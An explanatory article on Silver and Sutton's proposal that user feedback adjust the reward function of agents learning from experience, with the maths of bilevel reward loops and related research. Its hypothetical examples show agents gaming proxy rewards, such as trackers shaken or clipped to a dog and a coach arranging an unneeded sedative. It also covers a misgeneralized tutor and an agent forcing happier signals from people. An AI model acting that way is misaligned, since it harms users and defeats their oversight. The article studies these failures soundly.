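# Human feedback that adjusts the reward function of agents learning from experience

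## The proposal and the terms needed to follow it

Letting human feedback adjust the reward function is a proposed way to steer artificial agents that learn mostly from their own experience. The agent tries things, measures what happens in the world and learns to do more of whatever the reward function scores highly. Its users report how satisfied they are, and their reports change how the function scores results. The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton sketched the idea in April 2025 in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a book chapter about where they expect artificial intelligence to go next. They argue that when the scoring favours the wrong thing, people can often correct it gradually. Other researchers think the plan would fail with a capable enough agent, and still others would use the feedback differently.

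### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. An agent is a system that acts, observes what follows and changes its behaviour to obtain more reward. A chess program, for example, observes the board, makes a move, observes the reply, and at the end of the game receives a number, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers, and the designer normally writes it before learning starts. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action given what it has observed so far.

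Most chess moves earn no immediate reward, so the agent needs a way to tell good positions from bad ones before the game ends. It uses a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come from its current position. A value of 0.9 means the program estimates that it will win from that position about nine times in ten. A value function lets an agent accept a loss now for a gain later. This matters here because Silver and Sutton envision agents that pursue a goal for months or years, and a hard training session may leave a user worse off that day.

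Chatbots get their reward differently, because an answer about back pain isn't won or lost like a game. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare or rate a model's outputs and fit a second neural network, called a reward model, to those judgements. The reward model serves as the reward function where nobody could write one down. Developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

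Silver and Sutton object to rewarding an agent based on people's judgement of its actions before the results are known. For example, an expert decides whether a health agent's advice is good without waiting to find out whether the patient got better. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement. They contrast it with grounded reward, which comes from something measured in the world after the agent has acted, such as a heart rate or an exam result. In their view, an agent that learns from prejudgement usually hits a ceiling because it cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They point to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that have since changed how people play both games. Experts scoring each move by eye might well have marked down some of the moves in those strategies.

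They also write that RLHF avoided the need for value functions by using the expert's opinion in place of the machine's estimate. This is a little imprecise, since common versions of RLHF do train a value function, but it predicts only the score the reward model will give the finished answer. No part of the system estimates what happens to the person who acts on that answer, which seems to be their complaint.

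People can also supply grounded reward by reporting the consequences of an action. For example, a user might report whether a cake was tasty, how tired a workout left her or how much her head hurts. An expert who judges the cake from its recipe is only predicting the result. The same person could give either kind of feedback, depending on whether she judges the cake before or after it is baked.

### The era of experience

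Most of the chapter's eight pages concern capability, and only a small part concerns steering. Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and that imitation cannot carry a system past what people already know. They want new data to come from experience, which the agent generates by interacting with its environment and which should get richer as the agent improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started from around a hundred thousand human-written proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working against a formal proving system. They write that it became the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

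They expect agents of this sort to differ from chatbots in four respects:

- **Streams.** The agent lives through one long run of experience and carries what it learns along with it, where a chatbot typically starts each conversation more or less afresh. A language tutor could follow a learner for years and change its methods as it went.
- **Grounded actions and observations.** Besides exchanging text with a user, the agent runs code, operates a computer, reads environmental sensors or moves a robotic arm in a laboratory.
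- **Grounded rewards.** The agent learns from the measured consequences of what it does.
- **Planning from experience.** The agent builds a world model, a learned predictor of what its actions will lead to. A health assistant might use one to predict how a user's sleep would change if it recommended a local gym, and how it would change if it recommended a podcast. Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for a machine to think in.

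AlphaProof is a favorable example for the argument because a proof checker quickly returns an exact result. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier successes of reinforcement learning had the same advantage. Those systems did well on closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, but their success did not extend to open-ended problems, where many rewards are possible and all of them seem ill-defined. Anyone who wants an agent to learn from experience in a person's kitchen or workplace therefore has to explain where the reward will come from, which Silver and Sutton attempt in the chapter's section on rewards.

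### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton list more than twenty measurable quantities that could serve as rewards, including cost, hunger, profit, exam results, likes, income and energy consumption. A designer could in principle build a separate agent to maximise each one. Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued in 2021 that pursuing even a single reward well enough in a complex environment may be sufficient to produce broadly capable intelligence, because reaching a simple goal in such an environment often takes many different skills.

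Such an agent could be very capable and still be a poor assistant. Suppose its only reward is a lower resting heart rate for its user. If she asks for help with Spanish, it will probably not help, because her Spanish doesn't affect her heart rate. Her requests can redirect the agent only when fulfilling them happens to lower her heart rate. Even if she wants to get fitter, beta blockers would also lower her heart rate without improving her fitness. Her heart rate is a proxy reward, a measure that stands in for what she wants but only partly matches it. Silver and Sutton accept that a single signal does not appear to give people a general-purpose system they can steer.

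The proposal is to make the reward function a neural network. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number, the reward. Because the user's request is among the inputs, the network can select and combine the measurements relevant to it. If a user asks the agent to improve her fitness, the reward might depend on her heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If a user wants to learn Spanish, it might depend only on his Spanish exam results. The agent then learns by trial and error how to bring those measurements to the values that give the highest reward.

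After setting a goal, the user can adjust the reward while the agent is learning. Users give feedback, such as their level of satisfaction (the chapter's only example), and the system uses it to fine-tune the reward network, which means training it a little further. Silver and Sutton do not apply this step to their fitness example, but it might work as follows. Suppose the network puts too much weight on steps, and the agent learns to send the user on long walks at midnight. Her step count rises, but she sleeps badly and reports that she is dissatisfied. Fine-tuning should then shift weight from steps to sleep. Midnight walks would bring the agent less reward, so it should stop suggesting them and look for something better, without anyone telling it what that is.

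Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimisation process, in which user feedback is the top-level goal and the agent optimises grounded signals at the level below. The arrangement is attractive because, in their words, "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning." A wristband, for example, produces readings day and night, but its wearer will tolerate only a limited number of questions about how she feels.

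People's reports therefore enter in two places. A report of headache pain can be part of the reward, and a report of satisfaction can change the reward function. Whether a report of satisfaction is grounded depends on when the user gives it. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton call such reports "grounded human feedback", which is a fair description if the user has lived with the results. But a user in the second week of an exercise plan, whose effect on her heart will show in ten years, is closer to the expert judging a cake recipe, because she also answers before seeing the result. Silver and Sutton don't specify how long she should wait, so the objection to prejudgement could also apply to the feedback that adjusts the reward function.

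Silver and Sutton sketch this proposal in a few paragraphs, without giving an algorithm or reporting an experiment. They offer it as one approach that may meet the need and add that others may be possible. A builder would still have to decide how often to ask for feedback, whose feedback counts when a household shares an agent, how much one complaint should change the network, and what the agent may do while its reward is still wrong. Silver and Sutton later rely on this proposal when they claim that trial and error can often correct a misaligned reward function, though they acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

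### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

A learning agent can go wrong because its reward function is faulty, or because the agent has learned the wrong thing from a sound one. Silver and Sutton speak only of misalignment in general, but the distinction between these two causes is central to the debate over their proposal.

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. For example, a fitness assistant rewarded for the number of steps on its user's tracker might persuade her to clip the tracker to her dog. The assistant would then earn high reward under the reward function exactly as its designer wrote it, even though the user was not exercising. A better reward function that also used her heart rate would give less reward for the dog's steps, and the user could prompt this change if she noticed that she was no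 fitter.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent learns a goal that fits its past rewards but departs from the reward function in new situations. For example, an agent that tutors Spanish might be rewarded for its learners' exam results. So far, the more of its exercises each learner finished, the better he did in the exam. The tutor may therefore have learned to aim for finished exercises instead of exam results, and its record would look the same either way. Then a learner gets the chance to spend three months in Madrid. He would come back with a far better mark, but the tutor talks him out of going because he would do few exercises there.

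The tutor's reward function was already right, so user feedback has nothing to correct in it. More experience might improve the tutor's advice if some learners went to Madrid anyway and the tutor received their results. But its advice keeps learners at home, and those who stay have no particular reason to be dissatisfied. Adjusting the reward therefore addresses the dog's problem much more directly than the tutor's.

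### What has become of the proposal

Silver and Sutton released the text as a preprint of a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, an MIT Press book. In *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, Crouse (2025) described the book as forthcoming that April. Silver and Sutton have both since started companies to build agents that learn from experience.

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 and leads Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that learns endlessly from the consequences of its own actions, without pre-training or imitation. Kahn's September report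 covers the company's funding and new hires but mentions no published system.

Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, the lab's first research post concerns an algorithm that helps a network learn from the signals that predict something and ignore the noise. In an interview for Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two founders described plans for networks that keep learning without losing what they knew, abstractions that the agent finds for itself, and planning with a model it has learned. Javed said he would like to teach his own copy of a model something specific, without competing with 100,000 other users over what it should learn. But he was talking about knowledge, and the interview did not cover a reward function that users adjust.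 Such a function is also not among the three special features Sutton lists in the abstract of *The Oak Architecture*, his NeurIPS talk on the design that gave the lab its name. Neither man appears to have published an implementation of the loop.

The debate over this proposal has so far been about what would happen if someone built it. Silver and Sutton hold that user feedback can often correct a misaligned reward function step by step, before the harm grows large. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that no reward function yet proposed for such a feedback loop would make a powerful agent safe, with or without the adjustments. Other researchers would have the agent treat feedback as evidence about a goal it is unsure of, so that it has a reason to ask for guidance and accept correction.

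## How a two-level reward loop works

Silver and Sutton describe their loop only in words, but other researchers have studied closely related loops for more than fifteen years and have a standard way to write them down. The agent solves an inner problem by earning as much reward as it can. Whoever adjusts the reward function solves an outer problem by finding the reward function whose agent earns the best feedback. Together they form a bilevel optimisation problem, because judging an answer to the outer problem requires first solving the inner one.

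### The loop in symbols

Let $r_\phi(s,a)$ be the reward the agent receives for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The symbol $\phi$ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the reward function, such as the weights of a neural network. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the agent's policy, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy. At the lower level, the agent looks for the best policy under the current reward function:

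$$\theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, r_\phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The expression in brackets adds up the reward along a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent observed and did over $H$ steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as one now. Because outcomes are partly random, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the trajectories the policy might produce. The solution $\theta^*(\phi)$ is the policy with the highest average. It depends on $\phi$ because changing the reward function can change which policy is best.

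At the upper level, the aim is to choose the reward function whose best policy earns the best feedback:

$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}}\left[U(\tau)\right]$$

Here $U(\tau)$ is the feedback the user gives after trajectory $\tau$, such as a satisfaction rating. $U$ doesn't depend directly on $\phi$, so a new reward function makes no difference to the user until the agent has trained on it and started to behave differently.

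*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) generalises these two lines. It lets $U$ depend directly on $\phi$ and adds a term with which the designer can favour some reward functions over others from the start.

### A fitness coach with three weights

Suppose a fitness coach receives three signals about its user, each on a scale from 0 to 10: the steps her tracker records, her sleep, and the improvement in her heart rate. The reward function multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results, so $\phi$ consists of the three weights. To keep the lower level simple, suppose the coach has only three possible behaviours: coaching her soundly, pushing her into overtraining, or getting her to shake the tracker while sitting down. The numbers in this example are invented.

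| Behaviour | Steps, sleep, heart rate | Reward with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Reward with weights 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | Reward with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | User's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound coaching | 6, 7, 6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | **6.6** | 8 |
| B: overtraining | 9, 4, 7 | 8.3 | **7.3** | 5.6 | 3 |
| C: shaking the tracker | 10, 7, 0 | **8.7** | 3.7 | 6.2 | 2 |

The reward function first puts nearly all its weight on steps. The coach learns to have her shake the tracker, and she rates the coach a 2. Suppose the system responds by moving weight from steps to heart rate, which shaking the tracker doesn't affect. The coach now gets the most reward by overtraining her. She sleeps badly and rates the coach a 3. The system then moves weight to sleep, the coach settles on sound coaching, and her rating rises to 8.

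She never had to name the right weights or describe good coaching, but the system could not determine from her ratings which weight to change. It could have avoided the overtraining by going straight to the third set of weights after her first complaint, but a rating of 2 was equally consistent with either change.

### Ratings depend on what the agent does

In many bilevel problems, the upper-level data stay the same. For example, a developer tuning an image classifier's settings can test every version on the same pictures. In the reward loop, the data change whenever the reward function does. As long as the coach uses the first set of weights, the user gets only tracker shaking to rate.

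Chakraborty and colleagues argue that earlier RLHF methods give the upper level the wrong objective because they fit the reward model as if people's judgements would have been the same under any reward function. Changing the reward function affects both how the system scores behaviour it has already recorded and what the agent will do next. Refitting the reward model accounts only for the first effect.

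*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two levels can be solved separately if the upper level contains only a fixed dataset of people's preferences. A developer can fit the reward model first and then train the policy, as in standard RLHF. This seems to contradict Chakraborty and colleagues, but they draw their dataset from the current policy. A company that trains a chatbot once on stored comparisons is close to the case Li and colleagues describe. A coach that asks its user for a rating every week is closer to Chakraborty and colleagues' case, because last month's reward function determined what she is rating.

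### Data to fit, or a goal to reach

Silver and Sutton's chapter allows two views of what the feedback is for. The fine-tuning in the main text could treat ratings as data and fit the reward function to them, so that whatever users rated highly gets a high reward. In a footnote, they suggest that one may also view the feedback as a single reward function that forms the agent's overall objective. The system would then build a second, intrinsic reward function from richer signals and use it to train an agent that scores well on the overall objective.

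In the coach example, the third set of weights gives tracker shaking a higher reward than overtraining (6.2 against 5.6), although the user rates overtraining slightly higher. This is an error if the reward function is supposed to fit her ratings. But it doesn't need fixing if the reward function only has to produce an agent that she rates highly, because the coach picks sound coaching, which she rates 8.

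Fitting can also go wrong where the other approach does not. With three ratings and three weights, an exact fit exists. Weights of about −0.65 for steps, 1.21 for sleep and 0.57 for heart rate reproduce her ratings of 8, 3 and 2. But they also lower the coach's reward for every step she takes, because the two behaviours with the most steps were the two she disliked. More ratings of ordinary active days would probably correct this, but a neural network has far more than three weights to fit.

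The footnote cites a 2004 paper on intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning by Chentanez, Barto and Singh. Psychologists use "intrinsic motivation" to mean doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, and in machines the term has come to mean rewarding such things as exploration. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) then asked which reward function a designer or evolution should give an agent when the ultimate measure of success is something other than reward, which they call fitness. They define the optimal reward function as the one that leads an agent to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments.

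In one experiment, a simulated agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for every time step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat when it is thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each for a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Many of them produced fitter agents than any reward function based on fitness alone, and every one that did penalised thirst. Performance peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and some reward functions made it so rewarding not to be thirsty that their agents seldom ate.

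Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, wrote this down for a single designer:

$$R^*=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[U_{R_O}(h)\mid h\sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\right]$$

$M\langle G(R)\rangle$ is the behavior of agent $G$, trained or guided by reward function $R$, in environment $M$. The history $h$ is one record of that behavior, $U_{R_O}$ scores $h by the designer's objective, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the designer is willing to consider. This has the same form as the upper level above, with the designer's objective in place of the user's feedback. If $\mathcal{R}$ includes the designer's objective, the best reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ performs at least as well as that objective would.

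Sorg explains that rewarding an agent for something other than what the designer wants can give the designer better results when the agent has limits, such as too little time to learn or a poor model of its surroundings. In his test, an agent can eat worms, each worth 0.04 to the designer, or learn the harder routine of carrying worms to a pond and catching fish worth 1.0 each. When the agent had 25,000 steps or fewer, the best reward function led it to eat almost only worms, since it had too little time to learn to fish and then benefit from it. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward function led it to fish.

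But Sorg assumes that designers understand their own preferences and sets aside the problem of finding out what people want. Singh and colleagues likewise take fitness as given. Their results therefore support the idea that a constructed reward can serve a higher objective. They do not show that satisfaction ratings make a good higher objective, which Silver and Sutton also need.

### Refitting a reward model

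The most familiar way to build the upper level is to fit the reward function to feedback by running RLHF in rounds, as Christiano and colleagues proposed in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). After each round of training, people compare pairs of the agent's new trajectories, and the developers refit the reward model.

The fit usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability. If trajectories $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ have total rewards $R_0$ and $R_1$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

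$$P(\tau_0\succ\tau_1)=\frac{e^{R_0}}{e^{R_0}+e^{R_1}}$$

Under the coach's third set of weights, overtraining scores 5.6 and tracker shaking 6.2, so the formula gives a 35% chance that the user prefers overtraining. If she says she does, fitting adjusts the weights to raise that probability. This usually also changes the scores of behaviours she has not compared.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed that a user train the reward model while the agent learns from it. They assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, users can train agents to do things the users could not do themselves. Users also don't have to judge every action, because the reward model scores the rest, which is essentially the saving that Silver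 and Sutton hope for. Leike and colleagues add that success is not guaranteed.

This design is the easiest to build, and it would work with the grounded signals in Silver and Sutton's proposal if the reward model took sleep and heart-rate data as inputs. Its weakness, as described above, is that each refit improves the reward model's account of past behaviour but leaves out how the agent will respond to the new reward.

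### Implicit gradients

Before changing the reward, a system could also estimate how the agent will respond. Retraining the agent for every possible change would take far too long, but calculus can be used to estimate the response without retraining each time.

Suppose the coach decides only how many hours a day the user should walk, and its reward for $h$ hours is $\phi h-h^2$. The best choice is $h=\phi/2$. With $\phi=2$ it recommends one hour, and with $\phi=2.2$ it would recommend 1.1. Now suppose nobody knows the formula for the best choice. At the top of a smooth hill the slope is zero, so after a small change in $\phi$ the best choice must move just far enough to make the slope zero again. In general, if $V$ is the agent's expected discounted reward,

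$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2V}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2V}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}$$

The last factor measures how much a change in the reward changes the slope, and the factor in brackets measures how quickly the slope changes as the policy moves. For the walking coach they are 1 and −2, so the answer is one half, and raising $\phi$ by 0.2 should add 0.1 hours. The system calculates this from measurements around the current policy, without retraining. It then combines the answer with the ratings to find which change in $\phi$ would raise them. Each rating enters the calculation as a number, so nobody has to write a formula for how the user forms her opinions.

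The method requires behaviour to change smoothly as the reward weights change. The coach with three behaviours doesn't meet this condition. If weight moves gradually from steps to heart rate, the coach keeps having the user shake the tracker until the heart-rate weight reaches 0.15, then switches abruptly to overtraining. Before that point, small changes in the weights don't affect her rating, so the slope is zero and can't show which way to adjust them. A policy that picks each behaviour with some probability avoids this problem because the probabilities can shift gradually.

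Chakraborty and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, A-PARL, which in each round updates the policy several times and then the reward function once. They prove that, averaged over $T$ rounds, the squared slope of the upper objective shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The algorithm therefore approaches a point where small changes to the reward function no longer help, though a much better reward function may still exist. The proof assumes a single best policy for each reward function and exact values for quantities that a real system would have to estimate from samples.

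A-PARL was tested on three simulated robot tasks: walking, opening a door and pressing a button. It was compared with PEBBLE and SURF, two methods that refit a reward model in rounds, and with an agent trained on the true reward. A-PARL performed nearly as well as the agent trained on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than the other methods. In the door task, the robot trained with A-PARL opened the door at a stage of training where the one trained with PEBBLE got stuck.

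According to the paper, real people's preferences were hard to get, so a program supplied the comparisons. It based them on the true reward and added some human-like mistakes and short-sightedness. This is a reasonable way to test the algorithm, but the robots learned from preferences that were correct apart from these added errors.

When the feedback consists of comparisons, A-PARL's upper objective measures how well the reward model predicts which of two trajectories from the current policy the judge prefers, not how much the judge likes them. Even though the method takes account of how the policy responds, a reward function could in principle improve on this measure by leading the agent into behaviour that is easy to compare, whether or not anyone likes it. Nothing in the reported tests suggests that this happened.

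*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) separates the two levels more clearly. The upper level is a primary reward that correctly measures whether the agent did the task but may be given only rarely, such as one point for reaching a goal. A designer adds auxiliary rewards as hints, which may be misleading. The paper's method, BARFI, learns how much weight to give the primary reward and the hints in each situation, and can also add its own reward term. It evaluates each blend by how well the resulting agent does on the primary reward alone. It also favours blends that work for a short-sighted agent, since these tend to give the agent quick feedback on whether it is doing well.

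"Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization" compared BARFI with adding the two rewards, and with potential-based shaping, an older technique that gives the agent a bonus for moving to more promising states. The tasks included balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill.

| Task and quality of the hints | BARFI | Simple addition | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
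| Pole, good hints | 487 | 499 | 9 |
| Pole, bad hints | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| Car, good hints | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Car, partly useful hints | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four rows, though it did not have the highest score in every one. Shaping, oddly, got a perfect score on bad hints and almost nothing on good ones. Gupta and colleagues explain that shaping's guarantee covers bonuses that depend on the agent's situation, while these hints depended on its actions. A hint in favour of the right action could therefore become a small penalty for taking it.

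In a third test, on a small grid, the designer gave 100 points for reaching the goal and a misleading 50 for entering the centre square. That reward can lead an agent to circle the centre and never reach the goal. BARFI learned to turn the bonus into a penalty. In the last test, a simulated running robot lost points for the force it used. When that penalty was four times as large, only BARFI and a variant of it made progress.

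BARFI is perhaps the closest of these systems to the footnote's idea. Its hints correspond to steps and sleep, and its primary reward corresponds to the user's feedback. Unlike the user's feedback, the primary reward can come automatically from a simulator after every attempt, and in these tests it was always right.

More recent work applies the same mathematics to a dataset, with no user giving feedback while the model learns. In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) let the upper level choose a reward function so that the trained model gives high probability to a set of observed data. In a simple case with normally distributed data, they find the exact best reward, which penalises a model's errors less in directions where the data are noisier. They apply the method to classifying rows of tables and learning models of an environment.

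### Meta-gradients

Implicit gradients describe how the agent will behave once it has finished learning. To compute a meta-gradient, the system instead lets the agent take one or more learning steps on the current reward, checks how well the updated agent does on the upper objective, and traces the result back through those steps to the reward function.

Suppose the walking coach currently recommends half an hour and has a learning rate of 0.1. One learning step brings the recommendation to 0.60 hours with $\phi=2$ and to 0.62 hours with $\phi=2.2$. A meta-gradient over that single step therefore has the right direction but captures only 0.02 hours of the 0.1-hour difference that the change in the reward would eventually make.

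In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed a way to adjust the reward by gradient while an agent is running, for agents that plan by looking ahead. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) extended the approach to agents that learn a policy directly, in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. They add a learned intrinsic reward to the reward that defines the task, and adjust the intrinsic part so that the agent does better at the task. They compared it with agents that received only the task's reward, on Atari games and simulated robots. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) builds on their method with an intrinsic reward that takes into account the agent's whole history and the reward's long-term effect on how the agent learns.

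Following more learning steps shows more of how a change to the reward affects the agent, but the system has to store each step. Gupta and colleagues built a version of BARFI that does this. It also learned the running task, but its computing and memory needs grew with every additional step, and they do not recommend it. For an agent that learns about one person over several years, storing every learning step would be impractical. A short window needs less computing and memory and would suit an agent that never finishes learning, though it favours reward changes that look good early.

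### Reward code written by a language model

The upper level can also adjust the reward function without calculus. A language model writes the reward function as a short program, an agent trains on it, and somebody reports how the agent behaved. The language model then revises the program. If the fitness coach's user complained that she was exhausted, the model might add a line that gives no reward for steps after a night of less than six hours' sleep.

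Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, and Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, appeared in 2023 and apply this idea mainly to simulated robots. Eureka generates several programs, trains an agent on each, and uses the measured results to guide the next attempt. It can also take written comments from people. In Text2Reward, a user can watch the robot and describe what is wrong with its behaviour.

A comment carries much more information than a rating. "I'm exhausted" suggests a problem with sleep or recovery, while a rating of 3 doesn't indicate the cause. People can also read the program before an agent trains on it, which is hardly possible with the weights of a neural network. A revision can also add a signal that the old reward function didn't use, whereas the gradient methods above only adjust a function whose inputs somebody has already chosen. But the language model has to guess what the user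 meant and what the agent will do with the new program. In practice, this means trying several revisions, which is easy in a simulator but takes a lot of time with a person.

### When the user likes the wrong thing

All four designs are meant to produce whatever behaviour gets the best feedback. Suppose the coach gains a fourth behaviour, D, in which it arranges for the user to take a sedative she doesn't need. She walks little but sleeps soundly, so the signals are 3, 10 and 6. She feels rested and gives it a 9.

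Under the third set of weights, which had led to good coaching, sedation earns a reward of 7.8 and good coaching earns 6.6, so the coach switches to sedation. Her rating rises from 8 to 9, so the upper level treats the switch as an improvement and keeps the weights. A better optimiser would not help, because the weights that lead to sedation are now the best ones by her ratings. A reward function fitted exactly to her first three ratings would have given sedation a reward of 13.6 before she tried it.

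She rated how she felt, which is only a proxy for her health. The coach didn't have to deceive her or influence her ratings. To correct the coach, someone would have to know that the sedative is harmful and be able to include that in the feedback.

Even then, this coach could not recover. If her doctor took over the ratings and gave sedation a 1, sound coaching would again be the best-rated behaviour, but no set of positive weights on the three signals would select it. Overtraining and sedation average 6 for steps, 7 for sleep and 6.5 for heart rate, which equals or beats sound coaching on every signal, so one of the two must always earn more reward than sound coaching. The best the system could do is return to overtraining, which is rated 3. The reward function needs another input, such as a record of the user's medication, which no amount of feedback can replace. Silver and Sutton's neural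 network could take in many more signals than this coach does, so it would be less likely to have this problem, provided that someone connected the relevant ones.

### What the chapter leaves open

Silver and Sutton do not choose among these designs. They mention fine-tuning, which sounds like refitting, and a bilevel process that optimises user feedback, which is closer to the other methods. The choice affects how much feedback a user must give. Chakraborty and colleagues' method estimates the effect of a reward change from many judged trajectories. A program can supply thousands of these, but a person who rates her coach once a week gives only 52 ratings a year.

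They also leave open how often the reward should change. Implicit gradients assume that the agent has more or less finished learning from the current reward. If the system updates too early, it may attribute the agent's behavior to the wrong reward function. For example, the fitness coach might still be overtraining its user a week after the reward weights have shifted toward sleep, because it hasn't finished learning from the new weights. Her next rating of 3 would then count against the new weights, although the old ones caused it. Waiting avoids this error, but she gets bad coaching for longer.

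Silver and Sutton also don't say whose feedback should count. Leike and colleagues explicitly leave that question out of their own proposal, which deals with one agent and one user. In the sedative example, the answer can decide the outcome. If the user's 9 and the doctor's 1 count equally, sedation averages 5 and loses to sound coaching, provided the doctor, like the user, gives coaching an 8. If the user's rating has three times the weight of the doctor's, sedation gets 7 and still loses. Sedation wins only if the user's rating has more than seven times the weight of the doctor's.

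Finally, grounded signals will often conflict. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog essay that supports the general direction of Silver and Sutton's chapter, criticizes it for not explaining which observations should become rewards or which signal should take priority when two conflict. The neural network would have to determine both, and the right answer can change with circumstances. A user training for a marathon may accept a month of poor sleep that she would otherwise resent. The network could take her race into account because its inputs include her conversations with the agent. But it would still have to learn from her ratings that she minds the lost sleep less before a race, and it would have few chances to do so if she runs only one a year.

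## The case that feedback corrects the reward over time

Silver and Sutton expect people to keep finding and fixing faults in a reward function rather than get it right at the first attempt, much as the fitness coach's user got sound coaching only with the third set of weights. They make this argument in less than a page near the end of their chapter. They accept that learning from experience will increase certain safety risks, but think it may also bring some important safety benefits.

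### An agent that notices distress

An agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, while a system that stopped learning before its release may not adjust. Silver and Sutton give the examples of broken hardware, a pandemic that quickly changes society, and a scientific discovery that sets off rapid technological development. In a pandemic, a fitness assistant that had stopped learning might keep sending its user to a closed gym. One that was still learning would find that this advice no longer led to any exercise, and could try suggesting home workouts.

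People's reactions are also part of an agent's surroundings. Silver and Sutton think it may matter even more that an agent could recognise when it is causing concern, dissatisfaction or distress, and change its behaviour. These reactions could also ease the shortage of feedback. Between her weekly ratings, a user cancels sessions, replies curtly and mentions that her knees hurt, and an agent could learn from these without asking her.

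An agent can recognise distress without having any reason to prevent it. A fitness-coaching agent rewarded only for its user's steps might learn that long walks make her miserable and still recommend them, because her misery doesn't lower its reward. It would change course only if the reward function penalised her distress, or if her distress reduced her recorded steps, for example because she stopped wearing her tracker. Noticing distress therefore protects her only if the reward function is already at least partly right, or if someone can correct it.

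### Correcting the paperclip maker

Silver and Sutton use a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to show how trial and error could correct a misaligned reward function. In Bostrom's version, a powerful machine with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In theirs, people show concern, and the reward function changes before paperclip production uses up all the Earth's resources.

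Bostrom's paperclip machine keeps the same goal throughout, whereas proponents of this view assume that feedback keeps changing the agent's reward function. Suppose a factory agent gets one point for every paperclip. It buys so much steel that local builders run short, they complain, and fine-tuning adds a penalty for heavy steel use. The agent then runs its machines all night, the neighbours complain, and fine-tuning adds a penalty for noise. Nobody had to foresee either problem. Each correction only has to improve on the last reward function and arrive before the damage is permanent.

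Silver gave a fuller account in April 2025 in *Is Human Data Enough?*, an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. The presenter, Hannah Fry, pointed out that an agent told to minimise someone's resting heart rate could succeed by bringing it to zero. Silver answered that people should give feedback on the choice of measurements. A user who wants to be healthier might begin with her heart rate and later say that she also cares about her anxiety, and the system would then add a measure of anxiety.

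Silver also described a paperclip maker that has the overall goal of supporting human well-being and understands people's signals of distress and happiness. As soon as its paperclips began to distress people, it would switch to a different combination of measurements. He said that he didn't want to claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research, but he thought some versions might be more adaptive than today's systems and therefore safer. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes this passage and objects that an agent could also score well by forcing people to give happier signals.

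The loop in the chapter optimises user feedback, while the one Silver described in the podcast aims at well-being and uses feedback to measure it. When the fitness coach's user rated the sedative highly, a system optimising her feedback had nothing to correct. A system aiming at her well-being would have made a mistake that her feedback wouldn't have revealed. Silver didn't explain how a system could aim at well-being except through signals like hers.

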